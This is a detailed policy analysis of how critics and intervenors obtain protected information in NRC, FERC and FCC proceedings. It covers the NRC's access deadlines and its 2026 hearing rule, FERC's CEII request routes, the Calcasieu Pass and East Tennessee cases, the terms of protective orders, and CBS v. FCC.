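The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Urenco notice on Friday 10 January 2025. The table converts the day-by-day schedule in the accompanying order into dates. The steps after the protective order depend on when a judge rules, so the table assumes the fastest possible ruling, on the day the staff ask for it. A deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday moves to the next working day.

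| Day | Date in 2025 | For SUNSI | For SGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 January | Notice appears | Notice appears |
| 10 | 21 January (after a holiday) | Access request due | Access request due, with forms, fingerprints and fees |
| 20 | 30 January | Staff decide on likely standing and need | Staff decide on likely standing and need to know, then begin background checks |
| 25 | 4 February | Last day to challenge a refusal or a release | Last day to challenge a refusal |
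| 40 | 19 February | Staff's deadline to request a protective order | Background checks continue |
| 60 | 11 March | Hearing request due, with all contentions that need no protected material | The same |
| 68 | 19 March | Contentions based on SUNSI due | Background checks may continue |
| 100 | 20 April | Last reply on those contentions | Background checks may continue |
| 190 | 19 July | | Staff's deadline to request a protective order or refuse the reader as untrustworthy |
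| 218 | 16 August | | Contentions based on SGI due |
| 250 | 17 September | | Last reply on those contentions |

The first ten days are the hardest for a critic. The period included two weekends and Martin Luther King Day, which left six working days after the notice appeared, including the day of the deadline. In that time a local group had to find the notice, work out which documents it needed, explain its standing, and say why the public versions were inadequate. If it wanted SGI, it also had to recruit an expert and complete the vetting forms. The NRC considers a late request only if the requester shows good cause, including why it could not have filed earlier.

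A group that followed the plant closely could have started before the notice appeared. Urenco dated its application 29 August 2024, more than four months earlier, and the staff accepted it for review in November. By January, such a group could have lined up an expert and drafted most of its letter. The schedule therefore favours organisations that watch the NRC's files all year over neighbours who first hear of a project from the hearing notice.

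The wait for SUNSI is shorter but still takes up most of the time before the main deadline. With the fastest ruling, the group would receive the documents by 22 February, 17 days before its hearing request was due on 11 March. If the judge took more than 17 days to rule, the group would have to file its hearing request before reading them. It could still use them later, because contentions based on protected material are due 25 days after access or on the ordinary deadline, whichever is later. But it would have to write its first petition and study the protected documents at nearly the same time, probably with the same expert.

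Whether 25 days is enough depends on the material. An expert may need only an afternoon to see that a table omits a type of accident. Repeating a calculation could take weeks, especially if the company's method relies on software the expert doesn't have. At this stage, a petitioner only has to show a genuine dispute, not prove an error. Company engineers had no 25-day limit when they prepared the analysis, and NRC staff have much longer to review it.

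The problem with SGI is how late it arrives. The staff could take until 19 July to finish the background checks and ask for a protective order, more than four months after the ordinary deadline for contentions. The order allows up to 180 days for this, but a check may finish much earlier. If it doesn't, the other parties could be well into the case by the time someone files the first contention based on SGI.

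The same limits of 10 days for requesting access and 60 days for requesting a hearing still applied in 2026. In a notice about several licence amendments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) set deadlines of 6 March for SGI requests and 27 April for hearing requests. For an amendment at the St. Lucie reactors in Florida, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) required SUNSI requests by 21 August and hearing requests by 13 October. Both sets of dates fit the limits after allowing for weekends and a holiday.

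Both of these notices also involved a proposed finding of "no significant hazards consideration", meaning that the staff expect an amendment to a reactor's licence to have little effect on safety. If the staff make that finding final, the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC issue the amendment before holding a requested hearing. A critic who waits six months for SGI may then be contesting a change the plant has already made. The critic could still win, but the company would have to undo the change, and a board might be reluctant to order that.

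### Disclosure after a contention is admitted

A petitioner who becomes an intervenor gets a second way to obtain protected documents. Section 2.336, one of the general hearing rules in eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, governs what the parties must disclose to each other. In cases that began before the 2026 changes, each party other than the staff had 30 days after the order granting a hearing to disclose documents and name the witnesses it might call. Parties had to do this without being asked, but they only had to disclose documents relevant to the admitted contentions.

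A party could withhold a confidential document, but it had to list the document and give enough information for others to judge its claim. An intervenor could learn from the list which documents existed. Suppose Urenco had listed a calculation of the uranium in a particular vessel, dated after the application. An intervenor with an admitted contention about that vessel could then ask for the calculation by name, offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and go to the presiding officer if Urenco refused. Before the contention was admitted, the same person might not have known that the calculation existed.

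If the parties disagree about access to SGI at this stage, the presiding officer can order disclosure, but the reader must still have a need to know and pass the background check. An admitted contention makes the need easier to show, because the intervenor can connect the request to an issue the board has agreed to hear, but it does not speed up the check.

The NRC staff used to make their own disclosures and assemble a hearing file, which typically held the application, correspondence between the NRC and the company, and the documents behind the staff's review. This file was especially useful because an intervenor in most NRC hearings can't demand oral testimony or written answers from the other side before the hearing. The correspondence often showed where the staff had doubts about an application, which could lead an intervenor to the protected document that addressed them.

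### The 2026 hearing rule

The NRC's November 2026 rule reduces participants' disclosure duties, partly by adopting a common practice of leaving out non-public drafts and certain internal communications, according to National Law Review (2026). Intervenors lose little from that part of the change because they rarely received such papers. The rule also abolishes the staff's hearing file, which is a more serious loss.

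According to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*, the March proposal justified lighter disclosure on the grounds that technology has made information more available. This argument is reasonable for public documents, which anyone can now find in the NRC's online library, but much weaker for SUNSI and SGI, which the NRC keeps out of that library. Critics can use an access order to get protected documents, but they must request them within ten days of the notice, before the staff have asked most of their questions. An order is also of little help with a document that the company has yet to write.

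The rule sorts most contested cases into three tracks. Standard proceedings are for the most complex cases, including applications to build reactors with designs the NRC has not already approved and applications for some enrichment and fuel plants. Focused proceedings include most licence renewals and amendments. Expedited proceedings are for the simplest cases, such as small increases in a reactor's power and amendments that follow a template the NRC has approved.

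Reports differ on how long each hearing track will take. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the American Nuclear Society's news service, gives limits of 18, 12 and six months for the three tracks. National Law Review, which cites the rule page by page, gives about 11 to 13.5 months for Standard and Focused cases and less than six months for Expedited ones. It gives 18 and 12 months as the schedules for the underlying applications. The longer figures therefore probably describe the staff's review of an application, which the hearing is meant to fit within.

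Each hearing notice must now give a Standard Hearing Completion Date, as Newsroom America reported. After this date, some hearing schedules speed up, and anyone who proposes a contention on a new issue must meet the standards for reopening a closed record. These are much stricter than the ordinary standards, requiring that the issue be significant and that the evidence show it would probably have changed the result. An expert who gets access to SGI late in a case may therefore have to meet a much higher standard than one who got the same pages a few months earlier.

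Presiding officers also have shorter deadlines for ruling on hearing requests and contentions, which they can extend only if extraordinary circumstances prevent a timely decision. This may help both critics and applicants, because a slow ruling delays both. However, the target schedule in the Urenco order set no date for the ruling on a protective order, so a judge could meet every deadline for contentions while a critic was still waiting for the documents.

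The rule keeps the basic standard for admitting a contention but adds two requirements. A petitioner must name the legal requirement behind the contention and say whether it is one of omission (the application leaves out something it must contain) or adequacy (what the application contains is wrong or insufficient).

Redaction makes this choice harder. A critic who finds no analysis of a certain accident in the public version might file a contention of omission, then learn that the analysis is in a withheld appendix. The original contention would fail because nothing was missing. The critic would then have to read the appendix, find a fault in it, and propose a new contention of adequacy. A clear list of what each redacted passage covers would prevent much of this wasted effort, with little risk of revealing the applicant's secrets.

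The NRC dropped two proposals that would have made access more difficult. The first would have made participants argue the merits of contentions before a ruling on admissibility, which would have increased their need for protected evidence at the start. The second would have restricted representation by non-lawyers. A small group can still choose a member to represent it and spend its money on an expert who can read the protected documents.

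### The calendar under the new tracks

Accounts of the rule in National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe no change to the access order or its deadlines. If the NRC keeps the order in its 2025 form and announces a case on 3 December 2026, the first day the new rule applies, access requests would be due on 14 December and the staff would rule on them by 23 December. A requester refused on that date would have until 28 December to go to a judge, a period that includes Christmas.

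The staff would ask for a protective order for SUNSI by 12 January 2027, and hearing requests would be due on 1 February. If the ruling on the protective order were immediate, contentions based on SUNSI would be due on 9 February. For SGI, the staff would have until 11 June to finish the background checks and request a protective order. Contentions would then be due on 9 July and the last reply on 10 August.

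The next table compares these dates with the expected length of each track, counted from the notice. If the NRC counts from a later event, such as the admission of a contention, critics will have more time than the table shows.

| Track | Expected end, counting from the notice | Time left after the last reply on SUNSI contentions | Time left after the last reply on SGI contentions |
|---|---|---|---|
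| Standard or Focused | November 2027 to mid-January 2028 | About 34 to 44 weeks | About 12 to 23 weeks |
| Expedited | Before 3 June 2027 | Less than 12 weeks | None |

In the time that remains, the board must decide whether to admit the contention, the parties must exchange documents and testimony, and the board must hold the hearing and write a decision. SUNSI contentions should usually fit into a Standard or Focused case. An SGI contention could fit if the check finished early, but 12 weeks would be very little time for a dispute about whether guards can stop an armed attack.

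On the Expedited track, the hearing could end before the staff's deadline for requesting the protective order. This should be rare, because a small power increase or a template amendment seldom depends on a plant's security arrangements. SUNSI is more likely to cause problems. The case for a power increase may depend on a supplier's confidential data about fuel or measuring instruments, and a critic would have less than 12 weeks between the last reply and the decision.

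A shorter period for requesting a hearing would tighten all of these schedules. With 30 days instead of 60, the hearing request in this example would be due on 4 January, eight days before the staff's deadline to ask for a protective order. Most critics would have to write their first contentions entirely from the redacted version. They could add others after getting access, but the new requirement to label each contention would lead to more of the mistakes that redaction already causes.

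Starting hearings earlier may also force an intervenor to present its case before the staff have published their safety evaluation or the company has answered all of their questions. According to The Vanguard USA, NRC General Counsel Matt Pociask estimated that a hearing could begin within weeks of a contention being admitted, and expected hearings to finish no later than the staff's technical review. Some of the company's answers will contain SUNSI, and the intervenor will have to learn that they exist, obtain them, and show good cause for any new contention based on them.

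An early hearing also helps critics. Under the old sequence, the staff had often reached their conclusions before a board heard the objections, and then had a position to defend. If a critic with access to protected evidence finds an error while the staff are still asking questions, the staff can raise it with the company directly. This works only if the critic gets the evidence in the first months of the case.

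Vetting could start earlier without relaxing the security rules. Because a background check concerns the person, the NRC could complete it before publishing a hearing notice. Once a case began, the staff would only have to decide whether the person had a need to know. An expert who had already passed the check could then receive SGI on roughly the same schedule as SUNSI, perhaps five months sooner than under the Urenco timetable. The NRC would vet some people who never take part in a case, but the fee would cover at least part of the cost.

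## Requesting protected information at FERC

Outsiders can request protected documents at FERC in two ways. Under the intervenor route, a participant in a proceeding asks the applicant directly for CEII or privileged material the applicant has filed there. Under the Coordinator route, anyone can ask FERC's CEII Coordinator for CEII, even without a case before the agency.

The choice depends mostly on whether the document is part of the case. A town opposing a new gas pipeline, for example, would ask the pipeline company for the flow diagrams in the application. It would have to ask the Coordinator for the annual diagram of the company's whole network, which the company sends to FERC separately from the case. Contract prices and other privileged material are not available through the Coordinator, and people outside a case can request them only under FOIA.

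### The intervenor route

An intervenor requests protected material by writing to the applicant and enclosing a copy of the motion to intervene and a signed copy of the protective agreement that the applicant filed with the material. Unless someone objects, FERC requires the applicant to supply the full version within five days for a privileged document, or five business days for critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII).

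A motion to intervene that is filed on time takes effect without a ruling from FERC if nobody opposes it within 15 days, and it does not have to contain anything like the admissible contention the NRC requires. A critic in a FERC proceeding can therefore read the evidence before deciding what to argue. If nobody objects, no official checks the reader's background or need for the document.

This procedure does not require applicants to give intervenors their lists of affected landowners or privileged information about cultural resources. If FERC has sent a case to a trial-type hearing, the judge's protective order governs access instead.

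The applicant or anyone else may object to disclosure, either in general or to a particular reader. The applicant must then withhold the document from that reader until FERC or a judge orders its release, and the rules set no deadline for that decision.

A dispute over the Calcasieu Pass terminal in Louisiana, which liquefies natural gas for export, shows how long this can take. In February 2024 its owner, Venture Global, asked FERC for more time to bring the terminal fully into service, citing unreliable steam generators. BP, Shell and other customers wanted to read engineering reports that Venture Global had filed as privileged. The company had not filed a protective agreement, so customers sent it signed agreements based on FERC's model order. Venture Global replied on 26 February that it would release nothing unless FERC ordered it to. In March, after FERC's staff pointed out the missing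 agreement, the company filed one but still refused to release the reports.

On 10 June, FERC weighed the customers' need for the reports against the company's need to protect them, and required Venture Global to release them (*Order Establishing Procedures Before an Administrative Law Judge*, 2024). The company had argued that its request did not rely on secret information, but it had blamed the steam generators, and many of its filings about the generators were privileged. It had also failed to show why a protective agreement would be inadequate.

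FERC allowed up to 45 days for the parties to agree on terms or for a judge to impose them. Venture Global then had five days to supply the reports, and the customers had 15 days to comment. On this timetable, the customers might have waited until the end of July, about five months after the company's refusal. But FERC promised to consider their comments before deciding whether to give Venture Global more time, so they still had a chance to use the evidence.

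An intervenor's need must also match the interest stated in the motion to intervene. Earlier in 2024, FERC had refused an intervenor access to privileged information about another gas export project, Rio Grande LNG. The intervenor had joined that case because a carbon dioxide pipeline might affect an ancestral village and burial sites sacred to the intervenor's tribe, and the requested information did not address those effects. Someone who may need engineering data should therefore mention engineering concerns in the motion, even though they won't yet know what the data contain.

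Winning access to some documents does not guarantee access to later ones. In March 2025 FERC upheld a judge's ruling that Venture Global did not have to send Shell all its future non-public documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *FERC Upholds Venture Global Side in Disclosure Case With Shell* (2025).

### The Coordinator route

A request to the Coordinator must give the requester's name, any former names, job title and contact details, and identify anyone the requester is acting for. FERC also requires a statement of need, which must explain:

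- what task depends on the information, and why the requester cannot do it otherwise;
- whether other available information would serve the same purpose;
- how long the requester needs the information, and how urgently;
- whether the request is for a particular proceeding.

The requester must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a statement that the request is accurate. The Coordinator can also ask for the requester's date and place of birth.

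The Coordinator first gives the company that submitted the information a chance to comment. If the information is CEII, the Coordinator then balances the requester's need for it against its sensitivity. The rules do not set how much weight each factor gets. Presumably, a request for the locations of a utility's spare transformers needs a stronger justification than a request for an old flood study. The Coordinator can attach conditions to a release.

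FERC says the Coordinator "will attempt" to answer within the time that FOIA allows, normally 20 working days. The company gets five business days to comment and five business days' notice before a release, which together take up half of that time if they run one after the other. A requester who is refused can appeal to FERC's General Counsel, who decides whether the information is CEII and whether FERC should release it anyway. The requester must complete this appeal before going to a federal district court.

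Once FERC's staff have verified that a requester is legitimate and poses no security risk, the verification lasts for the rest of the calendar year, according to FERC's guidance page *Recent Highlights*. A consultant approved in December is therefore covered for only a few weeks. Each new request still needs its own explanation, and the company still receives notice. An organisation can apply for several people, but each of them must sign the non-disclosure agreement.

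### Order No. 702 and the non-disclosure agreement

Several of these arrangements date from Order No. 702, which FERC issued in October 2007. Under the order, FERC stopped asking requesters for Social Security numbers and would ask for their date and place of birth only when necessary. The order also extended FOIA's processing fees to CEII requests.

During that rulemaking, Dominion, an energy company, complained that FERC had no meaningful way to punish someone who broke a non-disclosure agreement. FERC replied that it could impose civil penalties and refer cases for criminal prosecution, and that nobody had yet accused a CEII recipient of a violation. The lack of accusations was weak evidence that the agreements worked, because the system was only four years old and the leak of an engineering drawing can easily go unnoticed.

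FERC's *Step 1* page has separate agreements for general requesters, journalists, consultants, state employees and federal agencies. Under the general agreement, recipients may use CEII only for the purpose they gave when requesting it. They must store it securely, report a data breach within two business days, and return or destroy the CEII within 15 days if FERC asks. These duties continue after the five-year CEII designation expires, until FERC or a court decides the information no longer needs protection. FERC can audit recipients and suspend them from appearing before it. The agreement also lists criminal fines of up to $25,000 a day for each offence.

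Recipients may discuss CEII only with people whom FERC has approved to receive the "identical" CEII. If a campaign group's lawyer has approval for one year's flow data and its engineer for another year's, they cannot discuss either set with each other. A recipient may still base advice on CEII. The engineer could tell the group that an objection is worth pursuing, but not show it the figures behind the advice.

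### What landowners, journalists and academics can obtain

Landowners get the easiest access, but only to a narrow set of documents. Someone who owns land that a project would cross, or land nearby, can get alignment sheets, which are detailed maps of the route, from FERC's staff. The landowner has to prove ownership but does not have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Several companies objected to this exemption in 2007. FERC answered that landowners might want to discuss a project with relatives or a lawyer, and it limited each owner to the sheets covering their own land and the adjacent parcels. Many alignment sheets are public because they lack the engineering detail that would make them CEII.

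Journalists can use the Coordinator route if they sign the media agreement. The agreement "strongly" encourages them to consult FERC's lawyers before publishing a story that uses CEII, but does not require FERC's approval. A reporter could, for example, use a protected study to check an official's claim about a dam, but could not print the protected details or discuss them with an editor who lacked approval for the same study.

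FERC has no special procedure for academics, who must show a need for critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) like anyone else. They can publish findings based on CEII if the findings do not reveal it, but they cannot share CEII with journal reviewers or researchers who want to repeat the work unless FERC approves those people too. This makes it hard for other scholars to check the results.

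### How often FERC grants access, and how long it takes

There seem to be no reliable published totals for how many CEII requests FERC grants or refuses. The best evidence comes from request logs that accompanied FERC's *Response Letter* (2016) to a FOIA request from John Greenewald, who runs The Black Vault, an online document archive. According to the archive, the logs run from 2011 to April 2016. They list 212 cases for the 2011 fiscal year, close to the roughly 200 a year that FERC reported in 2016.

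The first 16 cases in the 2011 log, all from October 2010, give a rough idea of how FERC handled requests. One requester withdrew. At least ten of the other 15 entries mention a release letter, and none records a refusal. FERC closed 14 of those 15 cases after 60 to 186 days, and the log lists the other as closed after about 14 months. The median was about 100 days, although the due dates in the log were about a month after filing. One closing date in the log is earlier than the date the request arrived, so these figures assume that it should be a year later. The sample is too small and old to establish how FERC performs today, but it suggests that in 2010 a requester was more likely to face a long wait than a refusal.

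The entries also suggest that the test of need was not strict. SESCO Enterprises asked for network diagrams covering dozens of utilities, gave its purpose as "Commercial reasons" and power marketing, and got a release letter after 67 days. The Mono Lake Committee, a California conservation group, waited 99 days for flood studies of a dam, which it wanted for its work with the dam's owner on restoring local streams. A consultant who wanted to check electricity grid plans on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, waited 132 days.

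Much of the delay seems to have come from FERC's internal process. In one case, the day after the request arrived, staff finished a step labeled "NC" in the log, which is probably the notice inviting the company's comments. FERC then took more than three months to issue an order.

### The East Tennessee pipeline case

In *East Tennessee Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, Judge Childs (2026) recounts how a group of gas distributors in the southeastern United States waited about a year for CEII. In spring 2023 their supplier, East Tennessee Natural Gas, asked FERC for permission to build new pipeline and replace existing facilities. The project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company wanted to recover part of that from the distributors. They intervened, arguing that cheaper alternatives existed and that the company had not shown a need for the project. Diagrams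 of how much gas the system could carry with and without the new facilities were important evidence of that need, but the company had filed the entire volume containing them as CEII.

In June 2023 a consultant supporting the customers asked the company for a different document, its annual system flow diagram for 2022 (Form 567). The company told him to ask the CEII Coordinator, and he did so the same day. A month later he had received no answer, and when he checked with the company, it had not heard from FERC either. The customers did not mention the request in the proceeding until April 2024, after FERC had approved the project.

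They then asked FERC to reconsider, arguing that it had decided too early. FERC denied the request on 20 May and began the process of releasing the form later that month, almost a year after the consultant had asked for it. By the end of August the customers had access to the forms for both 2022 and 2023. FERC invited them to comment on the data in August and again in October. They refused both times, saying the data had come too late to be useful. The company started the project in September, and in December FERC reaffirmed its approval.

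The customers took the case to a federal appeals court, which ruled against them on 28 August 2026. The court held that due process entitled them to "a meaningful opportunity to challenge new evidence", and that FERC had given them one. The court had reached similar conclusions in two earlier gas cases, in 2014 and 2015, because opponents who received documents late could still use them when asking FERC to reconsider. The customers also had to show that the delay had harmed their case, for example by explaining what they would have done differently with earlier access, but they did not. The court would not consider five other arguments, including a claim that FERC had ignored contrary evidence, because the customers had not raised them when asking FERC to reconsider.

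The customers' refusal to comment made the case easier for FERC to win. Childs warned that agencies do not have unlimited freedom to release documents after making a decision, and left open the possibility that some disclosures would come too late. A party that used data released late to identify a specific error would have a stronger claim, but it would still have to persuade an agency that had already decided, perhaps after construction had begun.

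The customers might have done better by using the intervenor route to ask the company for the flow diagrams in its application. The company would have had to supply them within five business days unless someone objected. The opinion mentions no such request. The customers could also have told FERC in 2023 that their request for Form 567 had gone unanswered, which would have made it harder for FERC to decide without addressing the unanswered request.

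### How FERC's vetting compares with the NRC's

FERC's Coordinator checks who a requester is and relies on a signed promise, while the NRC also requires a criminal history check for SGI.

| | FERC, Coordinator route | NRC, SGI |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the person | Identity and purpose; date and place of birth if FERC asks | Questionnaire, fingerprints, criminal history, employment, education and references |
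| Test of need | Need weighed against sensitivity | Necessary for a specific contention, and the reader has the skills to use it |
| Fee | FOIA processing fees | $369 per reader in January 2025 |
| Time | 60 to 186 days in 14 of the 15 cases sampled from 2010, and about 14 months in the other | Up to 180 days for background checks and the request for a protective order |
| Storage | A secure place that meets industry standards | A locked container, and a computer with no connection to an open network |

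The NRC's check can reveal a history of theft or violence that a person would not volunteer. It is less useful against someone with a clean record who intends to leak a document. It also keeps out some honest critics, who may not have time for it or may not want the government to examine their past.

FERC mainly relies on deterrence. Its agreements record who received each document, and recipients know that FERC can punish them. This should work well with lawyers and consultants, who need to keep appearing before the agency, but it would do little to stop someone who planned to attack a substation and was willing to lie on a form. The intervenor route is even looser, because the applicant may be the only one who considers whether a reader is trustworthy.

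The difference is easier to justify for some documents than for others. A plant's guard positions could help an attacker immediately, and few outsiders need them. Many landowners, consultants and rival companies have ordinary uses for a gas flow diagram, and a months-long background check would discourage many of them from requesting one. The fee would matter less, since checking one person for each of 200 annual requests would cost about $74,000 in total at the NRC's rate.

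Access at FERC has sometimes been slow despite its lighter vetting. Consultants and conservation groups waited about 100 days in 2010, and the East Tennessee customers waited about a year. The NRC also doesn't require a criminal history check for SUNSI, but its access orders give the staff ten days to decide on a request. A firm deadline for FERC's Coordinator would probably have helped the FERC requesters more than relaxing the vetting further.

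## Writing the protective order and enforcing it

Once someone qualifies to read a protected document, the protective order sets out what they may do with it. FERC's *Model Protective Order* is a useful starting point for drafters, and parties in trial-type hearings can adapt it to their own case. It has 21 numbered paragraphs and a short non-disclosure certificate for each reader to sign. FERC's *Revisions to Model Protective Order and Updated Procedure for Submission* (2016) explains that FERC revised the order in November 2016 to fit a rule that all confidential material, including CEII, should be called "privileged". The model order's term "Privileged Materials" therefore covers both trade secrets and infrastructure details.

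An NRC licensing board has less freedom when it writes an order for SGI. The NRC's handling rules bind every holder of SGI, whatever the order provides. Section 2.336 of the hearing rules lets the board add safeguards, but only with "minimum impairment" of the rights a party would otherwise have.

### Tiers of material

The model order puts privileged material and CEII in one tier, so the same people can read both, under the same storage rules. A party *may* mark material as privileged if it customarily keeps the material confidential and unrestricted release would risk business harm to the party or its customers. It *must* mark CEII. The two kinds differ mainly in what happens when someone challenges a marking.

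Protection extends to copies, notes and any information taken from a marked document. It does not cover material in an agency's public files or facts that are already public, unless they became public through a breach of the order. If a document leaks, the people who signed for it must therefore still keep it secret.

Other agencies use two tiers of protection. When reviewing two large cable mergers, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, issued a *Modified Joint Protective Order* (2014) that restricted access to confidential filings and put tighter restrictions on the most competitively sensitive ones. In a Texas case, the electricity company Oncor asked to change the state utility commission's standard order so that CEII would fall in its "Highly Sensitive" tier.

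A second tier lets more people read the less sensitive documents, but it gives companies another label to overuse. If only the top tier keeps a document from an opponent's own staff, a company has a reason to put awkward documents there. A drafter who wants two tiers should define the top one narrowly, for example by listing the types of document it covers.

### Who may read the material

The model order calls an approved reader a "Reviewing Representative". The following people can qualify:

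- FERC's trial staff in the case;
- lawyers who have entered an appearance for a party, and the colleagues and paralegals helping them;
- experts whom a party has hired for the case, and the experts' employees;
- a party's own employees or representatives, if they have significant responsibility for the case;
- anyone else whom the judge or FERC approves.

Each reader must first sign the certificate, except for paralegals and clerical staff working under a lawyer who has signed. The NRC does not make this exception for SGI. Before the reader sees any of the material, the reader's side must send a copy of the signed certificate to the lawyers for the company that supplied it, so that the company can object to a particular person. If a party wants to add someone outside the list, it must ask the company to agree, and the judge decides if the two sides cannot agree.

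The fourth group on the list matters most to small organisations. For example, a river conservation group could have its own staff biologist read a dam owner's flow studies instead of hiring an outside expert.

### People with competing duties

Some readers could misuse a secret without passing it on. A gas trader who learns a rival's contract prices cannot forget them at the next negotiation. The model order lets such people read the material but forbids them to use it to give anyone a commercial advantage. The rule covers anyone who markets energy, supervises people who do, or advises them. It is hard to enforce, because a trader who offers a slightly better price may have guessed it without using the protected material.

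In its merger cases, the FCC let only outside lawyers and consultants read the contracts, and only if they took no part in "Competitive Decision-Making", which at first meant negotiating or advising on a company's contracts with one of the merging firms. The FCC later widened the term to cover people working for competitors of anyone with an interest in the contracts.

Excluding people from access leads to disputes over individuals. Television programmers objected to all the outside lawyers for the satellite company DISH, and the FCC had to rule on it. In a specialised field, the people who understand the evidence best often also work for the industry. An engineer who can assess one company's nuclear fuel data may be designing fuel for another next year. If an order bars everyone in that position, an intervenor may not find an expert. A drafter could instead bar anyone who reads the confidential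 material from competing work on the same product for a year or two. An outsider can check compliance with that restriction more easily than how someone uses a number they remember.

### Counsel-only and expert-only access

Under counsel-only access, a party's outside lawyers can read the evidence but the party itself cannot. Companies often ask for this when the opposing party is a competitor. Orders usually let outside experts read the material too.

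Suppose a town opposes a gas pipeline, and its lawyer learns from a protected forecast that most of the expected demand comes from two factories. The lawyer can advise the town to keep opposing the pipeline but cannot explain why. The council must decide whether to spend more money on the case without knowing how strong it is. It also cannot judge a settlement offer for itself, or easily tell whether its lawyer has misread the evidence.

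The lawyer also loses information that town staff could provide. The town's economic development officer may know that one of the factories is about to close, but the lawyer cannot ask about it without revealing why the question matters. The judge may then decide the case on a forecast that the officer could have corrected.

Lawyers normally have to keep their clients informed. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, a court order may prevent this, and the lawyer is expected to obey the order. Lawyers need to take care even with routine paperwork. In one US trade case, a lawyer recorded company names in a time sheet, and the firm copied them into the client's invoice, which disclosed confidential information to the client.

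Expert-only access goes further by keeping the material from the lawyers. It might suit a detailed design that only an engineer could use. But the lawyers then have to question the company's witness about pages they have never read, and the expert may not recognise which facts matter legally. For example, an engineer might skip a footnote showing that the company finished a test after the date it had given the agency.

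A non-confidential summary would reduce these problems. In the pipeline case, the company could agree to let the lawyer tell the town that "the forecast depends heavily on a small number of customers". FERC's model order also lets any party ask the judge to change its terms, so a lawyer could request permission to show one page to one official. The judge is more likely to agree if the lawyer can explain what the official knows that the hired experts do not.

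### Storage, notes and copies

The model order requires only that the documents be kept in "a secure place." Readers may make copies and take notes, but the order also covers any copies or notes that reveal protected contents. Readers may discuss the material with others who have signed and who need it for the case.

Other regimes are more specific. The trade commission's form requires readers to keep the material in a locked cabinet or safe and forbids them to put it in a shared cloud folder unless only authorised people can open it. FERC publishes security controls with its CEII agreements, which include the *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information Media Non-Disclosure Agreement*. The controls cover encryption of files in transit, for example, and ban portable drives with no identifiable owner. The NRC's rules let a holder of SGI make only as many copies as necessary, and only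 after checking that outsiders cannot recover the pages from the copier's memory or network connection.

An order can also require people to read the documents in a supervised room. This makes leaks harder, but it limits the review. An expert who cannot take the numbers away may be unable to repeat a calculation with the usual software. If the company runs the room, its staff can see which pages the expert rereads and prepare their answers before the expert has filed anything. Using a room at the agency or a neutral law firm avoids this monitoring by the company.

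### Use limited to the proceeding

Readers may use protected material only as necessary for the case in which they received it. Without this clause, a company that disclosed its files in one proceeding might face several other lawsuits based on them. The model order still lets a party request the same documents independently in a second case, under that case's rules.

The clause is harder to defend when a reader finds a safety problem that affects other sites. Suppose an engineer reviewing one dam finds that a supplier's gates fail under a certain load, and that 30 other dams use the same gates. The engineer can tell FERC's trial staff, who are allowed to read the material. But the model order has no exception for warning a state dam regulator or the other owners, so the engineer would have to ask the judge for one. A drafter could avoid that delay by including an exception that lets readers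 report a serious danger in confidence to named public authorities.

### Challenges to markings

The model order's treatment of commercial secrets favours the challenger. A party that thinks a marking is wrong writes to the company and identifies the material. Protection ends after five business days unless the company files a motion with sworn statements showing why it should continue. The company also has the burden of proof. At FERC, by contrast, a document usually stays closed until someone persuades the agency to open it.

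If the judge rules against the company, the material stays protected for three more business days, and for another seven if the company appeals. This gives the company a short time to seek relief before the material can be disclosed.

None of this applies to CEII. A party that disputes a CEII marking must take the question to the CEII Coordinator, and the material stays protected unless the Coordinator decides otherwise. The distinction makes sense because an attacker could exploit a wrongly released diagram whether or not the utility missed a filing deadline. But the challenger loses the five-day default and must instead wait for a decision from an office that has sometimes taken months to answer a request.

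### Return and destruction

Readers can keep the material until courts can no longer review the case or any related FERC case. After that, if the company asks in writing, they have 15 days to return or destroy it. They may keep their notes and any filings, transcripts and exhibits that contain it, as long as they store them securely. The company can demand a sworn statement that the readers have complied. Letting readers keep their notes is sensible, because returning the notes would show the company how its opponent had analysed the evidence.

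The weakness is that nothing happens unless the company asks. The trade commission instead puts the duty on the readers. In its import injury cases, every lawyer, consultant and expert must file their own certificate within 60 days of the end of the investigation or court review. FERC's CEII agreement for state agencies describes the information as "on loan" (FERC, 2025). Under the NRC's rules for SGI, shredded pages count as destroyed if the strips are no wider than a quarter of an inch and come from several pages mixed together.

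Readers must keep the contents secret even after returning everything. The model order stays in force after the case ends, and it also binds people who have left the case, until a judge or FERC ends the order.

### CBS v. FCC

A carefully written protective order does not by itself justify showing confidential files to outsiders, as the FCC learned in 2015. In 2014 it was reviewing AT&T's merger with DirecTV and Comcast's planned deal with Time Warner Cable and Charter, which needed its consent because they would transfer licences. The FCC told the companies to file their contracts with television programmers, and proposed to let outside reviewers read them under a protective order.

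In *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tatel (2015) explains that CBS, Disney and other programmers objected to outsiders seeing their contracts and wanted only the FCC to study them. The programmers were not merging with anyone, but a contract between AT&T and Disney reveals Disney's prices as well as AT&T's.

In October 2014 the FCC's Media Bureau let the programmers object to individual readers, and promised that no one would see the contracts until the FCC and, if necessary, a court had resolved the objection. The programmers objected to all 266 requests for access. In response, the bureau's *Order on Reconsideration* (2014), issued on 4 November, gave readers the contracts five business days after the bureau itself rejected an objection. The commissioners upheld this on 10 November, over two dissents. On 21 November a federal appeals court suspended access while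 it considered the case.

The court ruled on 8 May 2015. From the FCC's own regulations and policy, it drew three things the agency had to show before disclosing the contracts:

- disclosure would serve the public interest;
- the benefits would outweigh the harm;
- the information was a "necessary link in a chain of evidence" that would resolve an issue before the FCC.

The FCC easily met the first two requirements. Outside reviewers might notice something important in the contracts that its staff had missed, and the limits on who could read them made the risk appear minimal. But the agency had shown only that the contracts were relevant, and perhaps central, to its review, without explaining why they were *necessary*. Other evidence, or the same evidence in a less revealing form, might have been enough. In a 2000 case, the same court had suggested that commenters could judge the FCC's audit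 methods using hypothetical or combined data instead of one company's records.

The court also rejected the five-day rule. The FCC had always allowed court review before disclosure, and it had neither admitted that it was changing this practice nor given a good reason. Its staff could keep reading the contracts while objections were pending, so the objections need not have delayed its own work. A successful appeal is of little use to a company whose secrets have already been disclosed. The court cancelled the FCC's order.

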